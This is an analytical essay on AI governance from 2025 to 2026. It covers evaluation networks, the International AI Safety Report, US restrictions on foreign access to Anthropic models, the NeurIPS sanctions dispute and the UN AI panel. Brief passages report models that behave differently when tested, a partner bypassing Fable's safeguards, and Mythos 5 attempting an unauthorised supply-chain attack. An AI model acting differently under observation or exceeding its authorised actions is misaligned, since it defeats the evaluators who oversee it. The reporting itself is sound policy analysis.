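According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members chose the network's new name to reflect "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, added that public trust depends on such work. Neither he nor the institute's interim director mentioned American objections to the old name, although MLex highlighted the dropped word in the headline of *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

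What the members did before and after the change is better evidence than their press release.

| Task set in 2024 | Before December 2025 | From December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Pledges of more than $11 million for work on AI-generated content | Papers on test methods from the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France |
| Testing | Joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025 | No new joint test in the network's published accounts |
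| Guidance | Lessons on method from the joint tests | Eight points of agreement in February, a first best-practice document in July |
| Inclusion | Tests in ten languages | Advice to test across languages and cultures, with the same ten members |

The first joint test used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led it and found that small differences in method could change the results. The second test compared how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. In the third, the institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack skills. Every member except the United States took part in the third test, five months before the network changed its name.

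The members therefore had a technical reason to work on measurement. One institute might ask a model once, in plain words, to break into a test computer, and the model might fail. Another might give the same model hacking tools and ten attempts, and it might succeed. The two tests measure different things, and a minister who reads both results will not know whether the model is dangerous. Evaluators call the second approach elicitation, a deliberate effort to bring out the most a model can do.

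The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026 the network's members had agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, say whether it measures a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and report enough for others to repeat it. In July, around a meeting in Seoul, members completed guidance that turned such points into instructions for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing scores, eliciting capabilities and keeping logs. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance as a complement to NIST's, so American work still has a place in the network's output.

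One question the members left open in February was whether evaluations should use a risk model, a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world damage. In 2024 the institutes had defined themselves as bodies that assess risks "in order to minimize harm". The network has moved some way from that purpose by leaving the question open, even if each point in its guidance would also help someone testing for biological weapons.

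The name change probably did more to protect the network than to weaken its purpose. An American official could hardly have kept working in a network of "safety institutes" after his own department had abolished the term, and the United States was still listed as a member in July 2026. The technical work has also become more detailed. But the joint tests, which members had to carry out together, have given way to documents, which are easier to agree on. No public record shows that the United States would have left if the name had stayed, and its absence from the third joint test shows that a listed member may contribute little.

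### Who controls the scientific report

The countries at Bletchley also asked for a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it, and *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls it "UK-funded". If Britain pays for all of it, the Herfindahl index of the report's funding is 1, the highest possible concentration. The British institute that coordinates the network also provides operational support for the report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). A British government that lost interest in the subject could therefore damage both the network and the report by cutting funding in a single budget.

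Other governments have little control over the text. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. Members advise the writers but, unlike government delegates at the IPCC, do not approve the report.

This arrangement makes the report quick to produce. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, with two shorter updates in between, a much faster pace than the IPCC's. The arrangement also concentrates responsibility in the chair, Bengio. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes that he now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI as well.

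Speed matters because the evidence changes within months. For example, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the second edition's finding that some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. A model that behaves well only when tested would undermine much of the institutes' work.

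### The American refusal

The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the second. Bengio confirmed this when the second appeared, and said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department, which the first edition had listed, did not answer a request to explain.

The reason is therefore unknown. American officials may have disliked something in the text. They may also have declined as part of a general withdrawal from international bodies, since the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. A department that had removed "safety" from the names of its own offices may also have objected to the word in the report's title, though no official has said so.

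It is also unclear how far the US government's position changed. The first edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump took office, and Joe Biden's administration had nominated the American member of its panel. Trump's officials inherited that support, and the second edition was the first on which they made their own choice.

The refusal had little effect on the writing. Americans could still contribute because their government's backing was never a condition of taking part. Scott Singer and Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, worked on the report with Bengio. Britain was paying for the report, so there was no American money to replace. The number of countries with a nominee on the panel fell from 30 to 29.

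The political damage is harder to measure. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government's agreement on the facts would matter most in a negotiation about limits. Foreign diplomats could quote the first edition to American counterparts as something the United States had supported, but they can't do that with the second, even on points where American officials' comments improved the text. Still, the same refusal would have done more damage in the IPCC, where governments approve the wording.

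The second edition was meant to inform the AI Impact Summit in Delhi later that February. Bengio did not expect the summit to produce treaties, but hoped it would help governments coordinate informally. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration, signed the one in Delhi, as did China. The Delhi declaration was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. That was consistent with signing, since the declaration gave no international body any power over American companies.

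At the end of 2026, the February edition was still current. Editions have come out shortly before summits, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, wants governments to link the report, the Singapore research priorities and the network of institutes to the UN's panel, so that these efforts no longer run largely in isolation. That would give the report a second institution to rely on if British support weakened, but it might also expose the report to disputes among the UN's full membership.

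### Models that one government can withhold

Writers can produce the *International AI Safety Report* from published research, but evaluators need access to the models themselves. The most capable models are closed. They run on computers their developers control, and outsiders use them over a connection the developer can cut. More funding does not solve this problem. The British institute has had £360 million of government funding, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British figure probably covers several years, but the gap is wide even so, and the developers are in CAISI's country.

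When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published results six days after the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

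On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries so they could repair their own systems. The organisations included South Korea's internet security agency and companies such as Samsung, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘미토스 수출통제’ AI 장벽 세운 미국…사이버보안 공동 대응 막힌 한국*. On the same day, an American executive order asked developers to let the government see their strongest models before release and before any other partner. The request was voluntary, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the threshold for coverage is classified, so a foreign institute cannot predict when it will have to wait.

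### The order of June 2026

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government moved from requests to an order. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside of the United States". Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with stronger safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and its quoted wording made no exception for allied governments. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company could not separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers late that night.

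American export law has long applied to sensitive technology that a company gives to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Lutnick applied it to people who only use a model and never receive its underlying files. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and reports doubts about whether the law allows it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the order was difficult for lawyers to assess because the government did not publish it.

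The two sides described the cause differently. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Amodei had refused to withdraw the model. Anthropic believed there had been a "misunderstanding", and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new models across the industry (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). If the worry was the safeguards, a ban on foreigners was a poor remedy, because American criminals could get round them too. The ban also shut out foreign evaluators, whose job includes finding such weaknesses.

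The government eased the order on 26 June, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies, and lifted it on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the restrictions on foreign institutes for weakening the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis. The EU had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

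The order lasted 18 days, but it gave foreign institutes reason to plan for another. The network's members met in Seoul in July and discussed how to test models that some of them had just been barred from using. Delegates asked that the American government inform them before it took similar action again. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads the South Korean institute, described their unease in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). He also feared that tighter American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

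### Withheld in September, restored in October

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access.

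The cause became clearer later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the British institute until American officials had tested them (summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, so the policy was either newer than the official claimed or unevenly applied.

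There is a reasonable case for an American review. A model that can break into computer networks is a danger to the country whose networks it has the most information about, and a few weeks of warning let defenders fix the worst weaknesses. A copy or a connection in another country also gives spies another target. But these reasons support a short delay better than they support excluding an ally's testers until after release, when they can no longer warn the developer in time. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the models in question, including Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September.

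Britain lobbied against the policy, and on 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would again be able to test American models before release. He was cautious about how long this would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain also wants to use its G20 presidency to agree on principles for the most advanced AI (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). It may struggle to press Washington for stricter rules while it depends on Washington's goodwill for access to the models.

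The AI Security Institute kept working during the dispute. On 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain. In early December *AI safety*, AIAIAI.FYI's running list of news, included a warning from the institute to British policymakers that methods of monitoring models were improving more slowly than the models. Americans use the same models, so they also lose out when a well-funded foreign laboratory cannot check those models for faults.

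### Can anyone guarantee access?

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, predicted more such decisions. He called any British strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute for more than another two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Washington can therefore see foreign institutes' requests for early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The June order and the September request both fit his view, but the October reversal shows that an ally can still bargain.

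Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blames the voluntary system and wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. The European Union has gone furthest in that direction. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI considers this fairer than the American approach because the EU has published the rules, but adds that developers are reluctant to open their models to an office that also regulates them.

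Such a law gives a government power over companies but not over the American state. If the US government forbade Anthropic to show a model to foreigners and the EU required it to, Anthropic would have to break one of the laws or keep the model out of Europe. Keeping it out would make European customers safer from that model, but European evaluators would still know nothing about it, and attackers elsewhere could use it against Europeans.

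The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on contracts with companies. Governments are the right parties to negotiate with. A guarantee would work best if it set a deadline, such as giving allied institutes a model a fixed number of days before release even if the American review is unfinished. Without a deadline, the United States could keep its promise and still deliver the model too late. An administration could still abandon such an agreement, but breaking a written promise to ten allies would be more awkward than phoning two companies.

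Foreign institutes can protect some of their work by testing open-weight models, which they can do without anyone's permission. The network's first joint test used Llama, and an export order can't recall files that people around the world have already downloaded. Open models have been catching up, and RUSI notes that some come close to the best closed ones on tests of cyber skills. But closed models have so far remained the best at devising new attacks, so institutes limited to open ones would tend to learn of a new danger months after an American company, and probably the American government, did.

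## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute and the division of AI research, 2026

In June 2026, an American government order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. Three months earlier, an American non-profit had told researchers at Huawei and other Chinese companies that they could not submit papers to a leading AI conference, although no official had publicly asked it to.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, began in 1987. Researchers submit papers for peer review and present the accepted ones each December. AI safety researchers publish there, and it is one of the few places where large numbers of Chinese and American AI scientists meet. A foundation based in California runs the conference.

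### From the handbook to the apology

On 23 March 2026 the foundation released its handbook for authors and reviewers. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that it was the first to tie submissions explicitly to American sanctions. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. It linked to a US government search tool to show which organisations it meant. According to Reuters, the companies listed there included Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC.

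The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional society for Chinese computer scientists, responded on Wednesday. It called on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and sending it papers, and threatened to take the conference off its list of recommended venues. The threat was serious because many Chinese universities consult that list when deciding on promotions and degrees.

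On Thursday the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and announced plans to drop NeurIPS from its own list, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the federation to which these societies belong, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (translated in Tang (2026), *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Some objectors worked outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, announced that she would not referee papers that year.

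On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped taking applications to fund travel to NeurIPS (*Statement*, 2026). It redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements when scientists apply for CAST projects.

NeurIPS reversed the policy later the same day. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the link led to "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologised. The organising committee, made up of volunteer researchers, added that it was "particularly saddened" by the mistake, which suggests that it had not known what the foundation was about to publish.

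### Three American lists

The search tool belongs to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury. The tool combines several lists with very different legal effects. People often bring up the Entity List in the same arguments, but that is a separate list kept by the Commerce Department, which added Zhipu AI to it in 2025.

| List | Kept by | What it forbids | Chinese examples |
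|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Almost any dealing, including services | About 873 entities |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | Treasury | Trading in the companies' shares and bonds | Huawei, SMIC |
| Entity List | Commerce | Exporting controlled goods and technology without a licence | Huawei, several universities |

The rule that bars an American pension fund from buying shares in SMIC does not apply to reviewing a paper by SMIC's engineers. A search for the company in OFAC's tool would still have found it, though. A cautious lawyer might well recommend searching everything, and a handbook writer could then mistake that advice for the rule. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* likewise reports that the wider restrictions limit business dealings but contain no rules on academic publishing or conferences.

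The correction left the SDN list in force. According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, the foundation still refuses papers from anyone on that list and from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" a listed person or institution. Reuters reporter Baptista notes that this was the conference's earlier practice. Several Chinese accounts said the March policy excluded 873 Chinese entities, but that figure counts only those on the SDN list, which still could not submit after the apology. Probably few of them do AI research, but the word "affiliated" could also cover, for example, a professor with a part-time post at a listed company.

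### What a publisher may do for a sanctioned author

American law does not forbid peer review for people on the SDN list as clearly as the foundation's page suggests. The Berman Amendment, a 1988 law, bars presidents from using sanctions to block trade in books, films and other "informational materials". OFAC took this to cover only finished works. On that reading, an American journal could reprint an Iranian article but might need a licence to improve it.

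In 2003 OFAC told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large engineering society based in New York, that it needed a licence to edit papers from embargoed countries. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that OFAC reversed this decision in 2004, allowing IEEE journals to continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

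If peer review of an Iranian paper falls within the exemption, a lawyer could argue that peer review of a paper by someone on the SDN list does too. The opposing argument is that the 2004 decision dealt with authors who lived under an embargo, whereas the government names each person on the SDN list individually. NeurIPS has taken the more cautious position. OFAC can fine an organisation hundreds of thousands of dollars for a violation without proving intent, and a conference has little to gain from testing the question in court.

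An organiser unsure of what the sanctions allow can ask OFAC for guidance or a licence. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least say whether it had tried. The foundation's handling of the subject does not inspire confidence, since its corrected page mistakenly describes OFAC as part of the State Department and gets the office's name slightly wrong.

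The IEEE had been through a very similar dispute in 2019. That May, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Within two weeks the IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, although they could still submit papers and attend meetings. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the CCF suspended its cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the listing required, learned that Huawei employees could continue reviewing, and lifted the restriction on 2 June, a few days after it became public.

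In both disputes an American organiser applied a trade or investment restriction to scientific work that the restriction did not cover. The IEEE was interpreting a new listing and had an official to ask, whereas nothing new had prompted the NeurIPS rule. That rule was also harsher, because it stopped people from submitting papers. The foundation's managers could also have learned from the 2019 dispute how Chinese societies were likely to react.

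### The foundation's address and the federation's money

The main 2026 conference is in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Holding it in Australia makes attendance easier for people who cannot get American visas, but US sanctions still apply because the foundation that runs it is American. For a coalition under this kind of pressure, where it is legally based therefore matters more than where it meets.

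Some researchers suggested in March that the foundation should leave American jurisdiction. The foundation behind RISC-V, a free design standard for computer chips, did this in 2020, moving its registration from Delaware to Switzerland because members worried about American trade restrictions. A Swiss NeurIPS would escape some of the risk, and its board could interpret Swiss law for itself. But American sanctions also bind American citizens and residents as individuals, and many of the people who run its peer review are American or work in the United States. Even if NeurIPS were registered in Switzerland, a program chair at Harvard could not handle a paper from someone on the SDN list.

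Chinese participation also depended on a hub, CAST. It calls itself non-governmental, but it works under the leadership of the Communist Party, and China's national scientific societies belong to it. Its statement directly affected only CAST's own travel grants and projects, and NeurIPS papers could still count if a Chinese society judged them worthy. A university could have kept rewarding them.

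Chinese scientists read the statement more broadly. A former area chair, a senior researcher who supervises reviewing, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. American researchers are also more cautious than the rules require. A computer science professor at an American public university told the magazine that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side" when dealing with Chinese colleagues, even though his own research is public.

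Unlike the French academicians who shut out German scientists after 1918, the NeurIPS organisers seem to have wanted everyone to take part. They seem to have excluded people because they misunderstood what their government required.

### Why the reversal took four days

The foundation could correct the rule easily. No official had to approve the change, and returning to the SDN list restored NeurIPS's practice from earlier years. Papers were not due until May, so the foundation did not have to reopen any decision.

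Keeping the rule would have badly damaged the conference. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an AI World analysis cited by The Wire China. The conference also depends on Chinese reviewers. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,575 submissions and 21,921 technical reviewers. If each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer must write about four. If a quarter of the reviewers refused to work but everyone still submitted papers, the rest would have to write more than five each on the same schedule. A boycott of submissions would have reduced that load, but the conference would have lost the papers.

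CAST's funding cut may have hurried the apology, but NeurIPS was probably already moving towards one. The CCF had called for a boycott two days earlier, and NeurIPS had posted a vaguer response on Thursday without apologising. The organisers were also hearing from reviewers outside China. CAST's statement came out shortly before the apology on the last day, and lawyers probably could not have produced a corrected policy in those few hours.

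### What changed after the apology

CAST did not restore the money or the recognition. The Wire China found in April that CAST was holding to its position, and there is no sign that it has changed since. CAST may have found the policy useful for reasons unrelated to the handbook. In the weeks after the dispute, it and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making those conferences more competitive, and the money no longer spent on flights to Sydney can help with that.

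In April, 16 Chinese societies in fields such as automation, electronics and computer science issued a joint declaration on AI governance. The fullest account in English is from CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, which quotes the state news agency Xinhua. The societies called for safe and responsible design and for all countries to take an equal part in research and governance, and they opposed "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'". Their complaint about barriers was partly justified after the events of March, but CAST, the federation with which all 16 are affiliated, was then penalising Chinese scientists for publishing at a foreign conference that had already apologised.

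Not every Chinese scientist withdrew. The list of the 2026 organising committee still includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. Lijun Wu, a Chinese research scientist, stayed on the committee but wrote on social media that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". Of the professional bodies' threats, the CCF's was the most likely to do lasting damage, but it applied only if NeurIPS did not correct the rule.

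Attendance figures do not exist yet, because the conference opens on 6 December 2026. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and accepted 102, but did not break them down by country. The most useful figure will be the share of papers with authors at Chinese institutions, compared with 2025, when the conference accepted 5,290 papers. Even a clear fall would not necessarily mean the field had divided, because a laboratory that boycotted NeurIPS in May could have sent the same work to another international conference a few months later.

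### Thirty years of joint papers

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether the field was already dividing. It uses 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, taken from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and 1.2 million non-AI papers that cited them. For each year, it maps two networks of countries, one based on joint papers and the other on citations.

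Raw counts mislead here because big countries have more of everything. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia only 52. But those 52 were 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, and Italy's 198 were 5% of its own. To correct for size, the researchers generated 500 random networks for each year in which every country kept, on average, its real number of partners and its real total of joint papers. They then scored each pair of countries:

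z = (*w* − E[*w*]) / σ

where *w* is the number of papers the pair really wrote together, E[*w*] is the average number in the random networks, and σ is the standard deviation across those networks. They called a partnership significant if its average score from 2017 to 2021 was above 2.

That threshold is demanding. Under the equations of their random model, σ is nearly as large as E[*w*] for two countries that publish together often. If the model expects 1,000 joint papers, a pair needs about 3,000 to score 2. A pair that writes 1,000 scores 0, one that writes 500 scores about −0.5, and one that writes none scores about −1.

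The United States had 46 significant partners and China had 17, mostly neighbours or countries with old ties to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China were not significant partners of each other. Given the threshold, that alone means little, but the two countries also wrote fewer joint papers and cited each other less than the model predicts, and both gaps widened between 2000 and 2021. The absolute numbers still grew throughout. Since 2008 no other pair of countries has written as many AI papers together.

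Gallo and colleagues also tracked how the 30 most productive countries moved relative to the two largest.

| Direction, 2000 to 2021 | Countries named |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

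The groups mostly stayed the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with other random models, though Australia then moved towards both countries. The table shows the direction of change, not how close countries are. India, for example, moved away from the United States but was still one of its significant partners.

### Are these two blocs?

Gallo and colleagues describe the result as polarisation into two spheres of influence and compare it to the Cold War. Their evidence for a widening gap between the United States and China is good, but the comparison goes too far because military alliances do not explain which way South Korea and Taiwan moved. Both moved towards China in AI research, although South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and Taiwan buys its weapons there.

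The most productive European countries also moved away from each other, though nobody thinks France and Germany are becoming hostile. The size of these countries' research output may be part of the reason. In a random network, two very large producers would write an enormous number of papers together simply because both are large. Real research groups can handle only so many partners, so they may fall short of that number whatever their governments do. Size can't explain everything, since Britain and Germany, the third and fourth largest producers, both moved closer to the United States. But this possibility makes a widening gap between two very large producers weaker evidence of political estrangement than it seems.

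The gap was already widening in the 2000s, long before the Justice Department began prosecuting academics with Chinese connections in 2018, though those prosecutions may have made it worse. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from another database, told The Wire China that Chinese-American partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has fallen in recent years. Gallo and colleagues found that joint papers were still increasing up to 2021. Both findings can be true if joint papers grew more slowly than other AI papers, though the databases also use different definitions of AI.

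The NeurIPS dispute came five years after the last AI papers in the Gallo data, so it cannot have caused the trend, and the data cannot show the dispute's effects. But a Chinese researcher whose collaborators are increasingly at home or in Singapore loses less by skipping an American-run conference than he would have in 2005, when he might have needed it to find a co-author.

### Safety papers, and what co-authorship misses

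There is much less evidence on AI safety in particular. Bucknall and colleagues found that China was the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers, but this is a raw count, so it doesn't rule out a split. In the Gallo data, the two countries were also the largest pair in AI as a whole, even as their collaboration fell further and further below the expected number. Applying the random-network test to safety papers would show whether the subject is an exception. This would require a reliable way to identify those papers, and their small yearly numbers would make the scores vary a lot from year to year.

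Joint papers only partly measure whether scientists from two countries work together. Databases assign authors to the country of their employer, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a former classmate in Beijing counts as Chinese-American cooperation, while a paper by that same scientist and an American colleague at Stanford does not. A joint paper may also reflect a friendship from graduate school more than any current exchange. Companies keep much of their work on their most advanced models unpublished, so the people who know most about those models may rarely appear in the data.

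Ideas also spread without joint authorship. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that Chinese developers built on a Western neural network design, and that the methods of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen have since changed practice elsewhere. Citations capture part of this exchange, but not what engineers learn by downloading a model and taking it apart.

Personal contact is harder to replace, and it seems to be getting rarer. Mengye Ren of New York University, a communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, said he sees very few collaborations between the two countries and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Organisers of safety dialogues depend on such contact more than co-authors do. The 2025 Singapore exchange, for instance, drew on people attending another machine learning conference. If Chinese scientists start to prefer conferences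 at home, the next organiser will have to persuade each of them to make a special trip.

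## The United Nations scientific panel on AI, 2025 to 2026

NeurIPS has to follow American sanctions law because an American foundation runs it. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an assessment body, belongs to the United Nations, so no single government can decide who sits on it. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and the General Assembly appointed them over American opposition. The panel still depends heavily on one prominent chair, who holds several similar posts, and on donors who have disclosed their names but not how much they gave.

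### Forty members and two caps

An advisory body convened by UN Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 proposed the panel. Governments took up the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and the General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025. Under Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. They can also publish shorter briefs on subjects they choose. The mandate excludes military AI, which Chinese and American experts have discussed privately since 2019.

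No more than two panel members may share a nationality, and no more than two may share an affiliation. The United Nations (2025) draft of 24 June limited only nationality, while the United Nations (2025) draft of 17 July limited only affiliation. The July draft also dropped a promise to consider governments' nominees, which the final text restored.

The nationality cap stops a large country from filling the panel, and the affiliation cap stops a company or university from doing so. With at most two members per country, the 40 must come from at least 20 countries, so the Herfindahl index for nationality cannot exceed 0.05. Neither cap covers funders, so members from 20 countries and 20 employers could all have grants from the same foundation.

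An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then proposed 40 members, 19 women and 21 men. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists nominees from countries including Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which had two.

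### The American vote against the panel

The August 2025 resolution on the panel passed without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States was the only country to vote against a different text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. American diplomats were therefore willing to object alone that day, but they did not call for a vote on the panel.

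When the UN General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the annual dialogue attached to it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer also quotes an American official as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and complaining that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way".

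The first complaint exaggerates what the panel can do, since it has no power to regulate anyone and must not prescribe policy. The complaint about selection is more justified. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its own offices reviewed the applicants, and the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so no country could vote against one candidate without voting against the other 39. Ukraine abstained. Its representative supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who he said managed a leading state-owned bank.

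The vote did not remove anyone from the panel. The two Americans could take their seats because members don't represent their governments. Nine days before the vote, the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had also come out without American backing.

### A first report in four months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met online for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The members met in person in Madrid in April. They released their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, 120 days after the first meeting. By comparison, the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a round of reports.

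The panel warned chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. It also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that clear evidence may arrive too late. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, child safety and the environment, which gives it a much wider scope than the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio summed up the safety findings more bluntly in a United Nations statement, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

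Critics responded within weeks. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, points out that one passage blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", while the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who make those decisions. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* agrees with the panel that countries relying on foreign models can lose control over standards and safeguards. The panel's proposed remedy, a Global AI Fund under UN auspices, comes close to prescribing policy, and the critique objects to it partly because privately funded data centres may still run on American chips and models.

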